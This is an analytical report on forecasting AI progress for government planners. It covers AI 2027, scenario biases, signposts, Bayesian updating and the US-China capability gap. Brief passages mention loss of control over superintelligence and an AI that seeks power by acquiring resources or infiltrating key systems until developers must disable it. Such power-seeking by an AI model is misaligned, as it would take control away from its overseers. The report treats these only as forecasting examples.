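Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a single story in dated episodes. They started with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. The fictional American company OpenBrain competes with a Chinese company, DeepCent, and builds AI that speeds up AI research. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. In one ending the race continues, and in a more hopeful one it slows down.

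Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is predictive accuracy, whereas most scenario writers deny that they are predicting anything. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working a story out in detail has value even if that story is unlikely. A story quickly becomes less likely as details are added. If it has ten independent steps and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all ten happen is only 35 percent.

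Readers tend to remember the date, which is easy to misunderstand. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so they thought AGI would probably take longer than it does in the story. They added a note explaining this in November 2025, seven months after publication.

AI 2027 contains numbers and dates, so its predictions can be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the story, estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The story had the best model scoring 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue rate, however, reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The story's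 leading company was three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, while the real lead appeared to be two months at most. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and they did not want those to dominate. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Averaging by category is reasonable, but outsiders would have been better placed to make that choice than people grading their own work. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent as more data came in.

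The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has changed its forecasts of what comes next even more. Its timelines got longer during 2025, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved that median up to mid-2028. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

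A much bigger revision came three months later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of AI 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, published that August, had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they roughly mean AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team working without AI.

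This milestone is stricter than full coding automation, so the dates are not directly comparable. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues say they could not establish why their model had been wrong. Still, the change is too large to dismiss. A government that had taken its planning date from Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast would have relaxed in early 2026 and had to start again in November.

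The order of events in such a timeline is more useful than the date. In AI 2027, AI speeds up AI research before it brings dramatic gains in everything else, so a ministry can watch for that speedup first. A dated story can also show that a response is too slow. The American government took ten months to correct its first chip controls. In AI 2027, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, which leaves time for one such correction.

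A vivid story also gets attention. In 2025, before publishing the eight worlds, Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he had shared AI 2027 very widely and called people to ask how right it was. Some technologists told him it was totally credible, and others were less convinced. As a planner, he treated powerful AI within a couple of years as distinctly possible but not inevitable.

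### Assumptions that all the scenarios share

Scenarios that differ in many ways can still share an assumption. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect advanced AI to do. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to neutralise everyone else's defences. According to the extinction doctrine, humans will lose control of superintelligence, so whoever builds it first will lose too. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economic or military order.

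The dominance and extinction views assume roughly the same pace of AI progress but differ on whether AI's makers can control it. In World One, a believer in dominance would therefore race harder, while a believer in extinction would try to stop everyone, including their own side.

Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a serious risk within their superintelligence worlds, but it is not one of their three questions. They suggest adding an axis for beneficial or dangerous superintelligence once superintelligence is clearly within reach. The four worlds with bounded AI would then drop out and the other four would each split in two, leaving eight. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right about 2027, waiting until then to add the axis would leave little time to plan for the dangerous worlds. A ministry can get most of the benefit now by asking what it would do in each superintelligence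 scenario if the developers could not control what they had built.

### Do scenarios improve judgement?

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Pavel and colleagues quote him in support of their scenarios, which are meant to make strange futures familiar enough to plan for. But familiarity is not evidence that a future is likely, and experiments suggest that a good story can make an unlikely future seem likely.

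In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second scenario cannot be more likely than the first, because it also requires the suspension. But the group that read about Poland gave an average estimate more than three times as high, because the invasion gave them a reason to believe relations would be suspended.

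Dividing a possibility into parts, known as unpacking, has a similar effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who considered natural causes as a whole put them at 58 percent of deaths. Others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73 percent.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same thing among experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which they considered detailed routes by which Canada or Japan might reach different futures. As they worked through the stories, they raised their probabilities until those for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 1, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effect was stronger among the most flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, because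 they could see how almost any of the stories might come true.

Other experiments have found benefits, though mostly of a different kind. Meissner and Wulf (2013) report in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* that management students who did a scenario exercise were less swayed by how a problem was worded. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) studied practitioners judging long-range transport investments. Working with several scenarios changed the practitioners' opinion of particular investments, depending on how each fared in them, and moved them towards more flexible options. It did not make them less confident overall, although advocates of the method might have hoped it would.

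None of these experiments tested whether governments that used scenarios were surprised less often, which would take decades and many governments. But together they give a fairly clear reason not to judge how likely an event is from a story about it. Scenarios seem more useful for finding and comparing options than for estimating probabilities.

Planners should estimate the odds of broad outcomes, such as superintelligence, before anyone reads the detailed scenarios, and then divide those odds among the scenarios. Rescaling the estimates to sum to 1 afterwards does not fully correct for the influence of vivid writing. Suppose vivid writing raises the four superintelligence scenarios from a combined 0.5 to 0.8, while the other four stay at a combined 0.5. Dividing everything by 1.3 brings the total back to 1 but leaves superintelligence at 0.62.

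Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, another RAND report, put less weight on probabilities. They advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, as defence planners already do for a war over Taiwan. They say, from experience rather than testing, that preparing for inconvenient cases often yields tools that also work in easier ones. This is sound advice for deciding what to rehearse, but a finance minister deciding how much to spend on each scenario still needs an estimate of how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also suggest asking conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment policy, because leaders have little use for a forecast that does not show what their decisions would change.

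### The ministry's set

The invented ministry's first two scenarios, a steady capability gap and a shrinking one, roughly match the answers "hard" and "easy" to Sullivan and Feldman's question about catching up. Both assume gradual AI progress. Combining two possibilities for the gap with two for the pace of progress gives four scenarios, few enough for a minister to remember. The planners discuss China's intentions within each scenario rather than as a separate axis, because Beijing's choice depends heavily on the gap and the pace of progress.

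They add a fifth scenario that they would not have found by following trends in AI. They start with an outcome the ministry badly wants to avoid, in which the ally that makes chipmaking tools strikes its own deal with China, and work back to how it could happen.

Finally, the planners write a dated timeline for the most demanding of the four scenarios, in which AI progress is fast and the gap between American and Chinese laboratories is narrow. In this timeline, AI begins to speed up research in March 2028, and Chinese laboratories match the leading American model by June. The planners then mark their own ministry's decisions on the same calendar. The network-defence contracts take nine months to produce anything, and the next scheduled strategy review is in 2030.

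## Choosing signposts and testing what they show

In the hypothetical ministry's most demanding timeline, Chinese laboratories match the leading American model in June 2028. By then everyone will know that the gap has closed, and a warning will come too late. The planners therefore work backwards from that date and ask what an observer would have seen 6, 12 and 24 months earlier. Many of these signs would also appear in their other scenarios, so they have to test each one before relying on it.

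### Working backwards from a scenario

For each date, the planners write down what must already be true if the scenario is happening, and then how much of that an outsider could see. The two often differ, because a laboratory can hide its test results more easily than the products it sells.

| Time before the match | What must be true by then | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (June 2026) | Chinese engineers know how to train strong models with far less compute | Papers describing the methods, and other researchers reproducing the savings |
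| 12 months (June 2027) | A laboratory has used the methods on a full-sized model | The release of a strong model that needed a tenth of the usual compute |
| 6 months (December 2027) | Chinese laboratories can repeat an American advance quickly | A Chinese model that matches the newest American one within four months of its release |

The date for the June 2026 entry has passed, so the planners can check it now. DeepSeek's papers arguably satisfy it. But DeepSeek might well have published the same papers in a scenario where the gap stayed at nine months, so the planners learn little from them.

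The dates also show whether a signpost leaves time to respond. The minister's review takes 30 days and the network-defence contracts take nine months, so the ministry needs its warning by about August 2027. The December signpost comes too late for the contracts, but the ministry could still take quicker steps, such as taking sensitive systems off the internet.

The exercise is harder for the ministry's fifth scenario, in which an ally that makes chipmaking tools strikes its own deal with China. Two years before the deal, toolmakers would be complaining about lost sales, and a year before it, the ally would be granting more export licences. Companies complain about lost sales under any export controls, so only the increase in licences would be a very useful signpost.

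*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with AI experts built around the same idea. In conversations of about an hour, the researchers, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, usually asked each expert to trace one path of increasingly strong signs, at three successive dates, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The dates were initially 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these did not suit experts who expected rapid progress, so the researchers soon let people choose their own. The ministry's spacing has a similar limit, because there may be nothing distinctive to see 24 months ahead if AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year.

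Planners who run out of ideas can try a premortem, which the CIA's 2013 training aid recommends. They suppose that their current judgement has turned out wrong and look for explanations that better fit the evidence against it.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator must be observable, appear early enough for a ministry to act on it, and be reliably measurable. It should also be hard for the rival to fake and more probable in one scenario than in another. Few candidate indicators do well on all five tests.

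The most relevant indicators are often the hardest to observe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) suggests signposts based on what AI can do in practice, such as automating research, working alone for long periods or contributing to military decisions. It prefers these to scores on static academic tests. Test scores are public, but AI companies hold the best evidence on automated research. Sarma and colleagues think outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would do far worse than the companies themselves. A ministry might get this evidence from companies at home, but is unlikely to get it from a rival's.

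An indicator is reliable if two people looking at the same facts would agree on whether the event had happened. "Matches the frontier within four months" is not reliable until the planners specify which models count, which tests they will use, who will run them and when the four months begin. McCaslin and colleagues had a team turn their experts' loose ideas into precise questions. The team compared several wordings and imagined cases in which each would give a false positive or miss the event. "AI seeks power" became a question about whether developers would have to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after behaviour such as acquiring significant resources or infiltrating key systems.

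Even a well-worded indicator can stop being useful. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI tests often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to tell them apart. When they published in early 2026, models were well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September the best score was 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The CIA's advice to reassess warning indicators regularly is therefore especially important for AI, and a yearly review may not be frequent enough.

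Test scores are also fairly easy to inflate, because a laboratory can train its model on the test questions or close copies of them. An analyst can keep an indicator that is easy to fake, but should give it less weight. The planners need numbers to work out how much less.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Before the evidence arrives, the ministry's planners hold a prior probability of 0.40 that catching up with the frontier is easy and 0.60 that it is hard. They judge that a Chinese model would match the American frontier within four months with probability 0.60 if catching up is easy and 0.15 if it is hard, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.15 = 4.

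By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the match happens:

- Old odds: 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67
- New odds: 0.67 × 4 = 2.67
- New probability: 2.67 / (1 + 2.67) = 0.73

Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 possible worlds, catching up would be easy in 40 and hard in 60. The match would happen in 24 of the easy worlds and 9 of the hard ones. Catching up is therefore easy in 24 of the 33 worlds with a match, or 73 percent.

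If the deadline passes without a match, 16 easy worlds and 51 hard ones remain, and the probability falls to 0.24. Planners often forget to lower their forecast in this case. If they raise it when a signpost appears but don't lower it when one fails to appear, it will drift upwards whatever happens.

Suppose a senior Chinese official declares in a speech that China will soon lead the world in AI. The planners expect such a speech with probability 0.90 if catching up is easy and 0.80 if it is hard. The ratio is 1.125, so the speech raises the forecast only from 0.40 to 0.43. The speech is almost as likely in the hard scenario as in the easy one, but an analyst who considered only the easy scenario could mistake it for strong support. The absence of such a speech would be more informative, lowering the forecast to 0.25.

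An indicator is weaker evidence if a rival can fake it, and the same arithmetic gives the size of the loss. Suppose a Chinese laboratory that has not matched the frontier has a 20 percent chance of appearing to have done so by training on the tests. The probability of an apparent match becomes 0.68 if catching up is easy (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20) and 0.32 if it is hard (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20). The ratio drops from 4 to about 2.1, and the forecast rises to 0.59 instead of 0.73. Using private test questions that the laboratory has never seen would undo most of this loss.

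All these probabilities are judgements, because there is no long record of AI races from which to calculate them. The planners can still check how much their uncertainty matters by trying different likelihood ratios. The match would raise the forecast to 0.57 if the ratio were 2, and to 0.80 if it were 6. If the minister would make the same decision at either figure, the planners don't need a more precise ratio.

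Bayes' rule also divides probability only among the scenarios on the list. An event with a probability of 0.02 in one scenario and 0.01 in the other favors the first by a ratio of 2, but it matters more that the event was unlikely in both. The CIA's training aid advises analysts to give isolated and irregular evidence extra attention, because it may be the first sign that the baseline assessment is wrong. A planner who sees several events that were unlikely in every scenario should consider whether the list is missing one.

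### Counting the same evidence twice

After the match, the planners notice that American companies are switching to the Chinese model. They had judged this switch three times as likely if catching up is easy (0.45) as if it is not (0.15). If they simply multiply again, the odds go from 2.67 to 8 and the forecast rises to 0.89.

That is too high. Companies are switching largely because the model is good, which the planners already know. The planners should ask how likely the switching is, given that the match has happened. Suppose they put it at 0.65 if catching up is easy and 0.50 if it is hard. The ratio is then only 1.3, the odds become 3.47, and the forecast rises to 0.78. That leaves 22 percent doubt, twice as much as a forecast of 0.89 would.

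This mistake is easy to make with AI because many signs that seem separate have a common source. Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies spending most are often those making the boldest predictions, so large investment is not independent confirmation of their leaders' claims that AGI is near. A company may also spend because it fears falling behind, whatever it believes about AGI.

Sarma and colleagues are less cautious about forecasts. They note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than it would if the sources were unrelated, because the people using these methods see the same new models and read each other's work.

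### Tying indicators to disputed questions

A ministry that tracks everything about AI will face more announcements than it can assess. Sarma and colleagues suggest identifying what experts disagree about before choosing indicators. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. They find three main disputes about AGI: whether current methods can reach it, how quickly AI could then improve further, and how fast it would change the economy. Their framework links five kinds of indicator to these disputes and to security concerns.

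| Kind of indicator | What to monitor | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memory alone cannot solve | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning, or do they face fundamental limits? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI largely does; AI's part in new lines of research | Could AI speed up its own development? |
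| Economic usefulness | Productivity of workers at different skill levels; use beyond pilot projects; national statistics | How long after AI becomes capable does the economy change? |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs; whether more compute still brings more capability | Does scaling up bring diminishing returns? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Government evaluations of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | When does a model's knowledge become an ability to carry out operations? |

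Sarma and colleagues intend the framework for continuing assessment and warn against treating its entries as automatic trip wires.

Starting from a dispute makes it easier to spot signposts with a likelihood ratio close to 1. People who think larger versions of today's models will reach AGI expect test scores to keep rising, and so do people who think something fundamentally new is needed. Another record score therefore does little to settle the argument. The two sides disagree about whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train will handle new kinds of problem, so results on such problems would be much more informative.

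The framework does not supply the likelihoods. For example, it links research automation to the speed of AI progress, but a planner still has to judge how probable a given level of automation would be in a fast scenario and in a slow one. It also has no indicator of who is ahead, and all five of its indicators could rise steadily whether China was three months or 18 months behind. The ministry can use the second row to distinguish fast progress from gradual progress, but it needs its own signposts for how far behind China is.

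### Ranking signposts by what they would change

An indicator with a high likelihood ratio can still be a poor use of an analyst's time if it is very unlikely to occur. McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by the value of information, which combines how far each answer would move a forecast with how probable that answer is. They express this value as the share of current uncertainty that answering the question would remove on average.

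The table applies their measure to three of the ministry's possible signposts. The prior is 0.40 throughout.

| Signpost | Probability if easy / if hard | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if it happens / if it does not | Uncertainty removed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model matches the frontier within four months | 0.60 / 0.15 | 4 | 0.73 / 0.24 | 17% |
| Official's speech | 0.90 / 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.43 / 0.25 | 1.4% |
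| Defector brings documents on a quick way to copy American models | 0.02 / 0.001 | 20 | 0.93 / 0.40 | 0.8% |

Uncertainty here means entropy, the standard measure in information theory, which is highest when a forecast is 50 percent and zero when the answer is certain. At 40 percent, it is 0.97 bits. Finding out whether the match happens would reduce it to 0.81 bits on average, a fall of 17 percent. The defector would almost settle the question but will probably never come forward. The ministry should listen if one does, but should not design its monitoring around that happening.

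The study's main question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, and drew 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then compared 13 of these with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones.

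This is encouraging for the method but is weak evidence about which questions are best. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like voting, bank accounts or the internet. Among the superforecasters, its score came mostly from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions start to resolve.

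A question about an AI arms race, which asked partly about high government spending in both the United States and China, ranked seventh of eight among the superforecasters' 2030 questions. On average, a "yes" would not have changed their estimate of the risk of extinction. An arms race may still be important, but an important subject does not always make a good signpost. A ministry worried about the balance of power has a different outcome in mind and would have to rank the questions again.

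Quick screening also worked badly. To save the experts' time, McCaslin et al. first asked colleagues who knew the experts' views to guess which questions they would value. A question about AI buying goods on its own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

To build a full conditional tree, McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" answers to four high-scoring questions. This avoids double counting because it doesn't assume that the answers are independent. If all four dangerous events happened, the superforecasters' estimated probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high. Multiplying the four questions' separate average effects would have given a factor of about 1,400 and a probability far above 1. A few extreme answers inflate those averages, but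 the example still shows that multiplying effects can produce very large errors. For the ministry, a tree with two or three signposts is probably enough, since each new one doubles the number of combinations.

### Do structured techniques improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies already teach analysts to compare evidence across hypotheses. The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to counter people's tendency to seek support for what they already believe. Analysts put the hypotheses in the columns of a matrix and the evidence in the rows, and mark each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. They set aside items that fit every hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), Heuer called ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

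ACH would correctly lead the ministry to discard the official's speech, but it doesn't account for prior probabilities. Suppose the planners had thought there was only a 5 percent chance that catching up was easy. A match within four months would raise that to 17 percent, so "hard" would still be much more likely. But an ACH matrix would favor "easy", because the match counts against "hard" and not against "easy".

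Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, knowing each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each. A randomly chosen half received ACH training and used the method on the problem. Nine of these 25 picked the most probable tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Only three of the ACH group took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the other 25.

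The ACH group was better at noticing which evidence distinguished between the tribes, but this did not make its conclusions more accurate. Its members also did poorly at proposing indicators, the last step of the method. Eighteen of them suggested 68 indicators, 27 of which could have supported or undermined their conclusion depending on the circumstances. Such indicators are not much use until someone specifies which circumstances would make them count for or against the conclusion.

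The experiment was small, and its participants averaged only 14 months in the job. Most of them also departed from Heuer's instructions, so it tested how analysts use ACH more than the method he designed. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method is unlikely to help with messy problems if it fails on a tidy one. This does not quite follow, because participants were given all four hypotheses, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of ones they would have missed. But Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used less tidy evidence, from sources of varying reliability, with 227 participants. The ACH group's probabilities were no more coherent than those of people who used no technique.

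Evidence on other structured techniques is thinner. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American agencies increasingly used them without systematically checking whether they worked. The paper's pilot study found that intelligence reports using the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes. Gustafson defends the techniques in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, arguing that they force analysts to spell out their reasoning. That helps when a minister or a successor has to check the work, even if the conclusion is no more accurate.

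The ministry should therefore keep the matrix but put probabilities in it. A British defence handbook comes close. According to Dhami and colleagues, it tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, but then has them score the answers from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. The planners should keep this question but leave the answers as probabilities, start from a prior, multiply by the likelihood ratios and mark the rows that depend on one another.

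They should also work separately before comparing results. The 50 British analysts gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to well over 1. Adjusting each person's figures to add up to 1 removed about a third of the error, and averaging the adjusted figures across all 50 brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few people, so a ministry with three planners could get much of it.

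## Measuring AI capability and the gap between rivals

One of the invented ministry's signposts is a Chinese model that matches the newest American model within four months of the American model's release. In July 2026, a Chinese company released a model that did so on some tests but not others. To judge such cases, planners need a fixed method for converting test scores into a gap in months.

### From test scores to months

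A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Because benchmarks saturate, usually within one to three years according to the research group Epoch AI, analysts combine many of them into one scale. They usually do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

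p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the recorded results. Models given different tests can then be compared on one scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

Next, the planners plot the best American score at each date and find when it first reached the Chinese model's present score. The time since then is the gap. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. A ministry that wants to know how long an advantage will last needs the forward-looking gap, but most published figures are backward-looking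 because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

Scores jump when new models are released, so the leader rarely had a model with exactly the follower's score. Analysts can estimate a range for the time gap from the release dates of the American models that scored just below and just above the Chinese one, or they can fit a trend line to each country's scores. Trend lines give steadier estimates, but they smooth over the sudden changes that a ministry watching for surprise most wants to see.

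Converting a gap in points to months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a lag of 8 points is about seven months (8 / 14 × 12). But in early 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed by 8 points and only four months on average. One likely reason is that the leaders had just jumped ahead, which widens the gap in points immediately but the gap in months only as time passes.

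### The eight-month estimate

The most cited official figure for the gap comes from the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Its nearest American equivalent was GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where V4 had an even chance.

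DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The difference depends largely on the choice of tests, as six of CAISI's nine tests show.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | Public | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 81% | 74% |
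| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 44% |

V4 did much worse on the two tests whose questions DeepSeek was least likely to have seen. It also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public, so leaked questions cannot fully explain its uneven scores.

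CAISI's weighting is open to criticism. It weights five fields equally, but this evaluation had only one test each for cyber and abstract reasoning. Those two tests and PortBench therefore carry half the weight, and V4 trailed most on these three. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably estimate a much shorter gap. In CAISI's favour, it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI also ran V4 on the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. These precautions matter because both CAISI, an American agency, and DeepSeek have an interest in the result.

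### How a gap can be both 3 percent and eight months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which compared benchmark percentages, concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology publisher. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both statements are compatible with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, which measures the time between the two countries' models reaching the same score rather than the difference between their scores on the same day.

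Percentage scores understate the gap between models when a test is too easy. A model that scores 99 percent has odds of 99 to 1 of answering a question correctly, and one that scores 96 percent has odds of 24 to 1, about a fourfold difference. Between scores of 53 and 50 percent, also a three-point gap, the odds differ by only 13 percent. On CAISI's scale, the first gap is about 246 points and the second about 21.

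The percentage gap between two models also depends on where the scale starts. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3. The gap is under 6 percent, or about seven and a half months at 14 points a year. The ECI has no natural zero, so Epoch could add 1,000 points to every score without changing what the scores mean. The gap would then be less than 1 percent, but it would still equal about seven and a half months.

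For a customer, the percentage gap in scores may be the better guide. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that for 98 percent of customers a difference of 1 or 2 percent isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. That gap therefore matters to a ministry trying to anticipate whose models the world will use, but to anticipate who will first gain a new capability, it needs the gap in months. The gap in months also misleads if progress stalls, because a model could then be a year behind its rival and score almost the same.

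### The Kimi K3 test

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it said performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) called Fable 5 the most advanced model widely available. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said America's commanding lead was "gone" and suggested that its eight-month margin had collapsed. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at "a matter of weeks".

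There was real evidence for this. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released seven days earlier, on 19 of them and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, on 12. A company's own list of results is weak evidence, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), an independent evaluation, also ranked the model second only to Fable 5 on a test of office work, with 1543 points against 1574. The test was private, so Moonshot could not have trained on its questions.

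scaling01 then converted K3's scores into months on two scales. On Artificial Analysis's general index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, where its preliminary score was 155.5, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or about six months by trend lines. The gap on the ECI is more than three times as long, mainly because the two scales cover different abilities. Agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 was strong, make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included no cyber tests and little serious mathematics. When Epoch tried K3 on FrontierMath's research-level problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

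The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. By that measure, K3 was roughly the model planners should have expected in July. scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese models would take to match Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April. On the Chinese trend, they would reach its estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90 percent range of 9 to 14 months.

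UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Kimi K3's release. They used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. The testers called these results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating came from this one benchmark.

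*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, is more favourable to K3. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a set of long attack scenarios. American models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and K3 has since done so too. Irregular concludes that the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks.

If the ministry's planners had accepted Moonshot's benchmarks, on which K3 narrowly beat a week-old American model, they would have counted the signpost as met and raised their probability that catching up is easy from 40 to 73 percent. On the ECI, K3 just missed the four-month limit, so they would have left the probability unchanged. The planners therefore have to choose the measure in advance, because after a release like this everyone involved has a reason to prefer a particular one.

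### The estimates side by side

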